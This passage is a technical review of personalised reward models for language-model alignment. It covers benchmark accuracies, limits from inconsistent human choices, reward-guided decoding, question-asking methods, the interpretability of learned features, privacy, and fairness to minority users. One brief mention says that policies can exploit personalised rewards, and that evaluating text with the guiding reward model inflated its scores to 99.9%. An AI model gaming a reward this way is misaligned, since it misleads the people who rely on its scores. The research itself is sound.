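Most models in the main comparison got no information about the person, yet Gemini-3-Flash picked the right response 75% of the time on average. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what people want and what makes an answer good in general. Gemini also wrote the responses, which might have raised its score.

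Five smaller models were fine-tuned on the filtered Arena data, which contain only 1,338 pairs. Averaged over all the questions, Group Preference Optimization and VPL each scored 65%, SynthesizeMe 60%, a pooled reward 59% and PAL 50%. The test withholds the user's profile by default, so knowing the user probably explains little of the lead that Group Preference Optimization and VPL had over the pooled reward.

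General reward models became less accurate when given the person's profile, which contained ten earlier questions with their explanations. The profile was more useful when another model first turned it into a list of what the person probably wanted from the new answer. Ma and colleagues present that step as a simple baseline, but the result suggests that reward models have trouble connecting old questions to a new one.

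### Why simulated users are easier

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested the same methods on an easy dataset and a hard one. The easy one contains summaries of Reddit posts and two opposed tastes in style, and each new user supplies 100 choices. LoRe's accuracy on it was 82.6% and PAL's was 87.0%, compared with 73.7% for a pooled reward. In PRISM, the hard dataset, new users supply 14.5 choices on average. The pooled reward's accuracy there was 77.9%, higher than LoRe's 66.0% and the 74.3% of PReF, the best personalised method.

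The published PRISM percentages are consistent with a test of 139 pairs, one for each new user, which would give each score a margin of error of about seven points. PReF's deficit could therefore be due to chance, but LoRe's probably isn't. Rezk and colleagues also report that running LoRe's published code didn't reproduce its claimed advantage over a pooled reward.

The two datasets obviously differ in how much history they have for each user. On Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that each extra past choice raised SynthesizeMe's accuracy by about 0.8 points, between two and fifteen choices. Some of that rise may come from a change in which users were tested, because only the more active users had fifteen past choices.

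Another difference is how often users agree. The pooled reward scores 77.9% on this version of PRISM but 57% on the filtered one, probably because the filter removed comparisons that nearly everyone judges the same way. On such comparisons, a representation of the user can't improve the predictions and may introduce mistakes. Simulations often leave these comparisons out, as Poddar and colleagues' did, which gives personalised models more room to improve on a pooled reward.

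Real users also bring up new topics. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each new conversation resembled the user's earlier ones. EpiPersona's accuracy was 4.3 points lower when the resemblance was low than when it was high. For two methods that write personas, one of them SynthesizeMe, accuracy fell by between 14 and 18 points. On the unfamiliar topics, EpiPersona led the next best method by about five points.

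This is the most specific evidence for EpiPersona's attempt to isolate lasting traits. But dividing the test pairs makes each group smaller, so the drops are less certain than the overall accuracies. Isolating lasting traits isn't a problem for a simulated user with one fixed taste, since a preference for short summaries applies equally to every post.

### The ceiling set by inconsistent choices

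Users do not always make the same choice twice, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored information about them, is one of the few papers to measure this inconsistency. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

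This figure can be turned into a rough ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that in every comparison the person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$, independently each time. The two answers agree if both go to the favourite or both go to the other response, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68, \qquad p = 0.8$$

If people are equally inconsistent on every comparison, a perfect model would always predict the favourite and be right 80% of the time. If they are completely consistent on 36% of the comparisons and pick at random on the rest, their answers still agree 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%. For any other mixture with the same agreement rate, the best possible accuracy is between these two values.

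The agreement rate is based on only 75 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about 11 points, which widens the range for the ceiling to between 57% and 88%. The study also found that choices people marked as only "slightly better" were less consistent, and excluded them when testing models. The ceiling for PersonalRewardBench could be lower than 80%, because its filter tends to keep comparisons with no obvious winner. An accuracy near 60% is therefore closer to guessing than to perfect, but by less than it seems.

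Inconsistency also shrinks the reward for getting a user right. Suppose a user acts on a settled preference 80% of the time, and that this preference matches the majority's in 70% of comparisons. A pooled reward that always predicts the majority's preference has an accuracy of

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

If a personalised model recognises a tenth of the cases where the user's preference differs from the majority's, and makes no new mistakes, it gains $0.03 \times (0.8 - 0.2)$, or 1.8 points, which is about the size of the gains on PRISM. Recognising all of these cases would add 18 points. It would add 30 for a simulated user who always chooses according to their preferences, and that user's history would contain no misleading choices.

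### From better predictions to better responses

Rezk and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward leads to better responses when it guides a policy word by word. Tuning a separate policy for each user costs too much, they argue, and generating many complete candidates is too slow. In reward-guided decoding, one shared policy proposes the most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the method picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

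$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{\text{so far}}) + w\, r(x, h, y_{\text{so far}} + v)$$

where $w$ sets how much the reward counts. The reward model has learned from complete responses, but here it has to score unfinished ones.

They applied this combined score to both responses in each preference pair to check whether it still favours the one the user chose. They then ranked the methods by how often it did and by ordinary reward accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation. This is 1 if the rankings put every pair of methods in the same order, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. It was between 0.08 and 0.31 on the Reddit summaries, depending on the size of the policy, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. At the highest of these correlations, the more accurate of two reward models was also better at guiding the policy about two times in three.

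Rezk and colleagues also built a dataset called Pref-LaMP, in which the right answer is something the user wrote. A policy reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and generates a title, and a measure called ROUGE-1 compares its words with those of the real title. These are the results for a policy with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
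| Guided by VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Guided by PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Guided by LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Guided by a pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Random examples of the user's titles in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Examples from similar papers in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. Across all methods, reward accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with ROUGE-1, between −0.11 and −0.15. Putting the user's own titles in the prompt worked better than any reward, but only for policies with at least 3 billion parameters.

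The result is a good reason not to treat reward accuracy as proof of better responses, but it doesn't show that accuracy is useless. The near-identical scores for PReF, LoRe and the pooled reward suggest that the rewards barely changed which titles the policy wrote. The preference pairs are also a poor test of personal taste. The rejected title in each pair comes from another researcher's paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can score well by picking the title that fits the abstract. That would explain why the pooled reward did best.

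The same experiment exposed the common mistake of evaluating text with the reward model that guided its generation. When Rezk and colleagues did this, the pooled reward model scored the guided title above the unguided one 99.9% of the time, though guidance raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point. *One Adapts to Any* warns that policies can exploit personalised rewards especially easily, because these are learned from so few choices.

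Guided decoding may be an unusually hard use for a reward model, since choosing among finished responses is closer to what the model learned to do. Ma and colleagues had six general reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, then had a language model check the chosen responses against each person's list of wishes. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its picks was 0.26. When they used the rewards to train the policy instead, the correlation was 0.37. For accuracy on the filtered Arena and PRISM data, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark accurately reflects a model's practical value. With only six models, however, a rank correlation must be almost 0.9 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

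### Asking the user about the response itself

A system can ask the user about the current request instead of predicting from old conversations. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called UserAlign. It generates a pool of responses, shows the user two at a time, and uses the answers to select one.

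UserAlign assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response, with unknown weights $\theta$. Suppose the features are how spicy and how plant-based a dish is. If the user picks spicy lamb at $(0.6, -0.6)$ over mild lentils at $(-0.6, 0.6)$, UserAlign discards all the weights with $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, which is half of the possibilities, because they would give the lentils the higher reward.

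To form the next question, the method pairs the response that looks best under its current estimate of the user's weights with the response that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no other response could be better by more than a set amount. The method is fast because it assumes every answer is free of error, but one careless answer can rule out the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are stable enough within a short session to justify this assumption.

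A study with 960 participants tested the method on food suggestions and generated images. At the end, participants compared the selected response with the model's default response. The table shows how often those who followed their own taste preferred the selected response.

| Task and number of questions | Random response from the pool | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 questions | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
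| Food, 10 questions | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 questions | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, 20 questions | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Asking users questions clearly helps, since a random response from the pool usually lost to the default. It is less certain that choosing the questions cleverly helps, because UserAlign's largest lead over random questions is nine points, with a standard error of about five. In every case, UserAlign did slightly better for participants who played a character than for those who followed their own taste, reaching 90.0% on images after 20 questions. Those differences could also be chance, but they are consistent with simple, invented tastes being easier to learn.

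These win rates are much better than the 58% accuracy on PRISM, but the task is different. The user answers questions about the same responses that UserAlign chooses from, and may already have picked the winner. Ten comparisons are also a lot of work for one dinner suggestion, and UserAlign doesn't keep the answers for the next request. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using answers from earlier requests to ask fewer questions, but this would again require predicting preferences across topics, which is difficult.

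## Whether people can read the learned prototypes and codes

Accuracy doesn't tell a developer what a reward model has learned about its users. If one prototype stood for people who trust confident answers, the developer would probably want to know before tuning a policy on it. Several papers call their prototypes or codes interpretable, usually after giving a few of them names. A name like "prefers concise answers" could be useful in three ways, and each needs its own test:

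- Agreement: people who see the same examples of the prototype independently choose similar names.
- Prediction: someone who knows only the name and a user's weight can predict that user's new choices.
- Control: raising the weight changes the responses as the name says.

People can agree on a name for a prototype even if the name doesn't predict what its users will choose. For example, they might agree that a prototype stands for formal language because its users mostly asked about legal documents, but those users might not choose formal responses when they ask for a recipe.

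### The rotation problem

When a user's reward is a weighted sum of basis functions, choices provide information about the sum but not about the separate functions. Suppose $\phi_1$ measures brevity and $\phi_2$ measures warmth. One user cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Now replace the functions with

$$\phi_1' = 0.6\,\phi_1 + 0.8\,\phi_2, \qquad \phi_2' = -0.8\,\phi_1 + 0.6\,\phi_2$$

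and change every user's weights in the same way.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of response A | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Scores of response B | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Weights of the brevity user | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Weights of the warmth user | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The brevity user's reward for A is still $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$, and for B it is $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$. The warmth user's rewards don't change either. In general, for any rotation matrix $R$,

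$$(Rw)^{\top}(R\phi) = w^{\top}\phi$$

so every prediction for every user stays the same, however much data there is. PReF's penalty on the size of the weights can't distinguish the two versions either. But the second function now rewards responses for being warm and long, which neither user wants. A developer who named it would be naming a product of the training run.

Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as PAL and LoRe do, rules out this rotation because the brevity user would need a weight of −0.8. The constraint still allows other changes. For example, the functions $1.125\,\phi_1 - 0.125\,\phi_2$ and $1.125\,\phi_2 - 0.125\,\phi_1$ give the same predictions if the two users' weights become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the original names would still be roughly right. But if every user's tastes were a blend between 70/30 and 30/70, the 70/30 and 30/70 blends could be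 the basis functions, and neither would represent a single taste. The constraint therefore helps most when some users have nearly pure tastes.

Codewords have arbitrary coordinates too. If they are rotated together with the encoder's outputs, each output still matches the same codeword, and the next layer can undo the rotation. But each codeword keeps the same list of assigned histories, so a person can read those histories and look for what they share. Training from a different starting point may still group the histories differently, and a codeword's effect on the reward can depend on which other codewords represent the user.

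Another way to choose between rotations is to favour representations with many zeros. In the table, each response originally had one score of zero, and the rotation removed both zeros, so this method would pick the original functions.

### Sparse features of preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used this idea to describe seven preference datasets, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Their method has four steps:

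1. An embedding model converts the two responses in a pair into vectors, and the method subtracts one vector from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, represents the difference with 32 numbers, or features. On average, only four are non-zero for a given pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses.
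4. A logistic regression estimates how the feature affects people's choices, after allowing for length.

To check a description, GPT-5-mini read 300 other pairs and marked which response fitted it better, if either did. Movva and colleagues kept the description only if the marks correlated significantly with the feature's values. They also tried two simpler sources of features:

| Source of the 32 features | Average correlation | Descriptions that passed |
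|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 |
| Most variable numbers in the embedding | 0.20 | 12.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.13 | 4.9 |

Sparsity clearly helps, but the standard for passing is low. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

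As a test of agreement, three machine-learning researchers rated the 47 features that significantly predicted choices in five of the datasets. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. This is encouraging, though accepting a proposed name is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

A harder check used Community Alignment, a dataset in which some annotators explained their choices. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The features capture some of the reasons people give, but many descriptions are general enough to match by chance.

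The features also predict choices fairly well. Movva and colleagues found that the sparse features had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. This tests the features' numerical values, not their names. A separate analysis tested a dozen names more directly by having GPT-5-mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some names predicted opposite choices in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

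Even a name that predicts people's choices can mislead readers about the reasons for them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the person had asked. The lower win rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators don't care about the environment, especially as 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

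The best evidence for control comes from Chatbot Arena, where one feature represented refusing a request. People strongly disliked refusals, even when the other response was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and retrained a reward model. As one would expect from the feature's name, the model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), while its other scores barely changed.

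Tests of features inside pooled reward models have been weaker. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features for a set of questions about truthfulness, and four of those features directly concern whether a statement is correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents selected features that GPT-4o named, such as one for ethical considerations. These examples suggest that the models contain recognisable concepts, but they don't show how much of a score the concepts explain.

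### A readable weight for each person

Movva and colleagues also used their features to represent individual annotators. For annotator $a$, the probability of choosing response A is

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma\,\ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta, \tau^2)$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants shared by everyone. The number $\beta_a$ shows how much this person likes the feature, $\beta$ is the average over all annotators, and $\tau$ measures how much they differ.

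The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its $\tau$ was 0.42, nearly twice the next largest. Most annotators strongly preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving active annotators their own $\beta_a$ for this one feature, based on up to 16 conversations each, raised AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

That is a small gain, but the representation is unusually easy to read. For example, a positive number on one feature means the person prefers paragraphs, and a negative number means they prefer lists. The representation also keeps minority preferences visible, because each feature's name describes a difference between responses and a person can be on either side of it. However, the method can't represent a preference that none of the 32 features captures.

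### Names for users' bases and codewords

Lee and colleagues named the basis functions in variational reward factorisation. For each one, they took ten preference pairs from the five nearest users and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe what drove the choices. The names included "Conversational & Natural", "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled". They then gave Claude individual pairs and asked which of the eight names best explained each choice.

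This classification doesn't test prediction because the model was shown which response the user had chosen. It also had to pick one of the eight names, so even a choice that fitted none of them got a label. Lee and colleagues don't report an accuracy or whether people would agree with the names. For four example users, the labels roughly match their positions among the bases. One user's choices mostly fell under two names, and that user's position was between the two corresponding bases. But four selected users can't show how often labels and positions match. The named bases came from a model with eight, although accuracy on PRISM was highest with twelve.

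In another experiment, they had GPT-5 mini write eight responses to each request, one in the style of each basis function's name, and let the reward model choose among them. They report how often a judge preferred the chosen response to a pooled reward's choice. They could also have tested control by checking whether each basis function gave its highest score to the response written in its own style.

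For EpiPersona, Zhang and colleagues sampled 45 users and measured how much each pair's codewords overlap, using Jaccard similarity (the number of codewords both use divided by the number at least one uses). After 750 training steps, most similarities were close to zero. By step 2,250, some groups of similar users had appeared, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as preference clusters.

Low overlap is weak evidence of individual taste, because random codes would produce it too. Two users who each drew ten codewords at random from 256 would have a similarity of about 0.02. The later groups are more interesting, but their members might share topics instead of preferences. Comparing codeword overlap with how often users agree on the same responses would help show which they share. Zhang and colleagues don't name any codewords, so their result doesn't address any of the three tests.

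EpiPersona bases its claim of readability on the version that writes a description of what the user wants. A language model correctly predicted 59.4% of choices on PRISM with these descriptions and 56.3% without them. The descriptions therefore improve prediction modestly, but each one combines all the user's codewords with the current conversation and doesn't explain what any one codeword means.

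CURP represents each item in a user's history with four codewords. Wang and colleagues interpret individual codewords, using the example of a set of news articles about Donald Trump's travel ban that share codeword 40 in the second position and 101 in the third. Among 3.6 million items, 1,059 have this combination, and 99.2% of those are about the same topic. They interpret the first position as the type of content, such as legal proceedings or media coverage, and the fourth as the framing, such as a court challenge or personal impact.

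The topic result is convincing for this one topic, but the rest comes from the researchers' own reading of examples. Each position is a quarter of the numbers in an embedding, and the method doesn't assign it a meaning. A topic also isn't a preference, and CURP can give identical codes to users who react differently to the same thing, as the differently tagged films showed.

Written personas need no naming step because they are already text. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) similarly summarises a whole dataset's preferences as short written principles. But readable text can still be wrong or useless for prediction. In Ryan and colleagues' experiments, the 70-billion-parameter judge predicted choices slightly less accurately with a persona than with no information about the user. Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences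 as the method of Findeis et al., which missed the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena.

### How a name can hide a minority

The way people choose examples for naming could hide users with rare preferences. This argument is based on how the procedures work, and the papers above don't test it.

The earlier codeword at 1.06 represents 45 users at 1 and five users at 1.6. If a developer names it from the five users nearest to it, as Lee and colleagues did for their bases, all the examples come from the 45. The name might be accurate for them and wrong for the other five, but it would apply to all 50. The profiles of those five would then be easy to read but describe other users' taste.

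Choosing examples at random helps only a little. If 10% of the examples come from the minority, a random sample of ten contains no minority examples 35% of the time. When it contains one or two, a language model summarizing what the examples have in common may leave them out. A more reliable check would test predictions based on the name separately for the users furthest from the prototype. The naming procedure should also allow "no single description fits" as an answer.

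### The privacy of a readable profile

If a user can read and correct a profile, other people can read it too. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned representations may reveal a user's political beliefs, health conditions or socioeconomic status, even if the user never stated them. EpiPersona's written descriptions have a field for the user's social identity, role or profession, which the model fills in when it can infer one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that companies or governments could use such profiles for covert surveillance, or to write persuasive messages aimed at a person's psychological vulnerabilities.

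Leaving the representation as unnamed numbers doesn't remove these risks, since a model may be able to infer private information from a code that no person can read. Wang and colleagues suggest that keeping the codebook separate from the language model could help protect privacy, but they don't test this. Movva and colleagues propose personalising only features that seem low-risk, such as formatting, and leaving out politics.

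Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping users' data on their own devices or applying differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Differential privacy could disadvantage minorities, because noise strong enough to hide one person may also hide a preference that only a few people share.

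## How much accuracy minority users lose, and what recovers it

Users with rare preferences barely affect overall accuracy because there are so few of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for minority and majority users, then proposed their own remedy, PAFO.

### The gap in two simulated populations

In the small version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15 users out of 100 with the lowest support rates, meaning that the fewest other users share their choices. In DSP, the support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style, so the minority is the users who prefer one of the three rarest of the five styles, each preferred by 5% of users. Zhao and colleagues made both populations unbalanced on purpose, so their results show how the methods treat rare preferences, but not how many real users have them.

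| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (latent code) | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (a vector for each user ID) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

VPL and Group Preference Optimization both use information about the user, yet they are about as inaccurate for minority users as the pooled reward on DSP, and less accurate than it on PersonalLLM. Little of this shows in overall accuracy. On PersonalLLM, Group Preference Optimization's overall accuracy is 80.6%, 2.6 points below the pooled reward's, while its accuracy for minority users is 23 points lower and well below chance.

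Without information about the user, a reward model can do no better on DSP than rank the five styles by popularity. That ranking is always right for users who prefer the academy style and right 75% of the time for those who prefer business, which averages to 93% for the majority. For the minority, who prefer the other three styles, it is right 25% of the time on average. Mistakes in recognising styles would pull both figures towards 50%, which fits the pooled reward's 79% and 31%. VPL and Group Preference Optimization score nearly the same, so they probably made almost no use of the information they had about each user.

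P-RLHF does much better for minority users, but only if they are seen users. Even for them, a gap of 19 points remains on PersonalLLM and 9 on DSP. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line relating each user's accuracy to their support rate. With the pooled reward on PersonalLLM, accuracy rises by 7.7 points for every 10 points of support, compared with 5.2 points with P-RLHF.

The PersonalLLM figures for the minority are rough. They come from 300 test pairs (15 users with 20 each), which gives a margin of error of five or six points. The 15 users also probably share just one or two sets of preferences, since the whole population has only about ten. Another random draw could produce a minority that is easier or harder to predict.

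### Eight users with plenty of data

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets, with far more data for each user. The first dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts, judged by the five most active human annotators. The second, P-SOUPS, simulates six users with opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style. The third is a version of PersonalLLM in which eight reward models stand in for users.

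On P-SOUPS, at least 30% of users disagree with the majority on 98% of the pairs. With the largest training set, the pooled reward model was 49% accurate, compared with 62% for VPL, 80% for a separate reward model for each user, and 86% for P-RLHF. But P-RLHF needed a lot of data to outperform the separate models. With 1,000 training samples, it was 55% accurate and they were 74% accurate. Personalisation improved accuracy much less for the human annotators, who agreed more often. P-RLHF was 68% accurate for them, and the pooled model was 64% accurate.

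Dong and colleagues call someone a minority user if they disagree with the majority vote more than half the time. Only user 8 in PersonalLLM qualifies, agreeing with the majority on 33% of pairs.

| Reward model | Users 1 to 7, average | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 77% | 35% |
| VPL | 77% | 35% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 71% | 81% |
| P-RLHF | 88% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 71% |

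VPL's accuracy matches the pooled reward's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

The score for Group Preference Optimization conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that it was the worst method for minorities on PersonalLLM. It was also the best method Dong and colleagues tried on new users, with 83% accuracy from 30 choices each, compared with 74% for the pooled reward. Having thousands of choices per user instead of 20 may explain the conflict. However, the method scored below 50% for two of the other seven users, so it may just distribute its errors differently, and one minority user isn't enough to tell.

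### Why minority users lose accuracy

Zhao and colleagues attribute minority users' lower accuracy to the training data and the loss function. A rare preference appears in few pairs, so it has little influence on the training loss, and minority users may also supply fewer or noisier choices. Interference is another possible cause, because users share most of the model's parameters and fitting a common preference can undo progress on a rare one. Neither paper tests these causes separately, but their results help narrow them down.

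Noise can't explain the lower accuracy for minority users in either simulation, because every simulated user chooses with perfect consistency and supplies the same number of pairs. Noise may well widen the gap for real people.

User 8's results give a rough measure of how much accuracy a user can lose by sharing a model. A model trained only on this user's choices was 71% accurate, 11 points below the average for the others, so this user's preferences seem harder to learn even with a dedicated model. Moving from separate models to P-RLHF, which shares parameters, lowered user 8's accuracy by 14 points and raised the average for the other seven by 6. User 8 made one eighth of the choices, so the training loss favoured the other seven users, but the model may also have lacked the capacity to fit everyone. Training larger models on the same data would help separate these explanations.

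A lack of data about the minority doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on PersonalLLM. When Zhao and colleagues continued training P-RLHF on minority users' pairs alone, of which there were only 300, minority accuracy rose from 70.3% to 86.7%, but majority accuracy fell from 89.3% to 74.5%. On DSP, the same step raised minority accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% and cut majority accuracy from 78.4% to 49.4%.

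The DSP result is less impressive than it looks. If one specialist model serves all three minority styles, it can reach 75% without distinguishing their users, by ranking the academy and business styles last. Part of a specialist's gain comes from not having to serve majority users.

### Whether personalisation makes models less safe

Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a reward model that already scored well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones.

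| | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled reward | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled reward | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, pooled reward | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93% | 84% |

Dong and colleagues call the losses a "personalization tax". The name is misleading, since the pooled reward lost more than the separate models on every dataset. The cause seems to be training on preferences unrelated to safety, with or without personalisation. They report one safety score per method, so it isn't clear whether a model tuned for user 8 lost more than the others.

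### Giving minority pairs more weight

The simplest remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on the user's group $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w_g \log \sigma\big(r(x,h,y^+) - r(x,h,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

Zhao and colleagues gave the majority a weight of $w_g = 1$ and tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for the minority. Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting raised minority accuracy from 70.3% to 73.3% on PersonalLLM and from 69.7% to 72.7% on DSP. Majority accuracy rose by less than a point on PersonalLLM and fell by two points on DSP.

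These weights are very mild. A weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of the total to just under 19%, while giving both groups equal influence would take a weight of 5.7. Zhao and colleagues also chose among the three weights partly to protect majority accuracy. A stronger weight might recover much more minority accuracy or reduce majority accuracy much more, and the experiment doesn't show which.

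Reweighting helps little if the model has no representation of the user. In the earlier population, 80 users favour response A and 20 favour B. Giving the smaller group a weight of 4 reduces the pooled reward gap to zero, so the model can't predict which response any user prefers. Any larger weight makes it predict B for everyone. A personalised model can do better because it can raise B's reward for the 20 users alone.

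Zhao and colleagues tried a second simple fix, a penalty on differences between users' reward distributions. It raised minority accuracy by one point on PersonalLLM and slightly lowered it on DSP.

### Training for the worst-off group

Reward models can also be accurate for every group while the policy still favours the largest. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose theorem about single rewards appeared earlier, proposed max-min training for this problem:

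$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over groups of users, and the policy is as good as its result for the group that gets the lowest reward. Training has three steps:

1. Sort users into groups and fit each group's reward by expectation-maximisation, with yes-or-no memberships instead of probabilities.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy.
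3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran an experiment with Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in which the first step sorted every simulated user into the correct one of two groups within four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each tuned policy's answers with the untuned model's, for three pairs of opposed tastes. For the second group in each pair, the policy tuned with max-min training won 60%, 56% and 56% of comparisons, while a policy tuned on a pooled reward, with that group outnumbered ten to one, won 45%, 46% and 45%. The first group's win rates were also slightly higher with max-min training.

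Part of this advantage comes from the data. The groups used to learn the max-min rewards appear to have been equal in size, and the pooled reward also did better with equal groups, with win rates of 52%, 54% and 53% for the second group. Compared with those results, the max-min gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 prompts in each test, all three gains could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues list a related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which tunes the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model. It uses a distributionally robust objective, meaning that it prepares for the least favourable mix of groups. In its basic form, such an objective is

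$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s pairs. The worst mix puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group until another one does worse. Unlike max-min training, this method doesn't need a common scale for the groups' rewards, because the loss depends only on differences between rewards.

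### When a tiny or noisy group decides

A group's size doesn't appear in the max-min objective, so a very small group can have as much influence as everyone else together. Suppose each group in the 80/20 population assigns a reward of 1.1 to its favourite response and −1.1 to the other, and the starting model writes both equally often. The max-min policy then also writes both equally often, and would still do so if only one user in a hundred preferred B.

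Max-min training is based on the egalitarian principle that a society should be judged by its worst-off members, and supporters of that principle think the rule should work this way. The majority also loses little when one response can suit both groups, as the short, positive film review did. The objection is much stronger when the groups want opposite things. In that case, a personalised reward would serve both groups better if the developer can tell their members apart.

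The max-min objective is harder to defend when a group's answers are noise. If a group answers at random, its fitted reward is zero for every response. No change to the policy can raise this reward, and every change incurs the KL penalty. If the other groups' rewards are positive, the random group is always the worst off and the best policy under the max-min objective is the untuned model, so a few careless annotators could block all tuning. The loss-based version has a similar problem, because random answers are the hardest to predict. Training would concentrate on the random group, with little pressure to serve the others well.

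A developer could reduce this problem by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable by a model trained for that group alone. The random group's excess loss would then be about zero. The developer could also set a minimum group size, because accuracy estimates for small groups vary a lot. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing a population more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and each has 50 test pairs, the worst of them will typically appear to be about 60% accurate, and training for the "worst-off" group will target one that only looks worse by chance. But a minimum size also excludes the smallest real minorities.

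*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) includes a lemma that max-min training selects the group whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning the group with the weakest preferences. That fits the random group, but the lemma can't be true in general. If one group's rewards for two responses are −3 and −1, and another's are −0.3 and −0.1, the first group is worse off under every policy, although the second has weaker preferences.

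### When the tiny group's reward is wrong

A small group may have too much influence and still be badly served. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that, under max-min training, the minority's score came close to the majority's only once the minority reached about 20%. With a smaller minority, both groups got worse results than they would have with the true rewards. Training still optimized for the worst-off group, as intended, but it used a poor estimate of what that group wanted.

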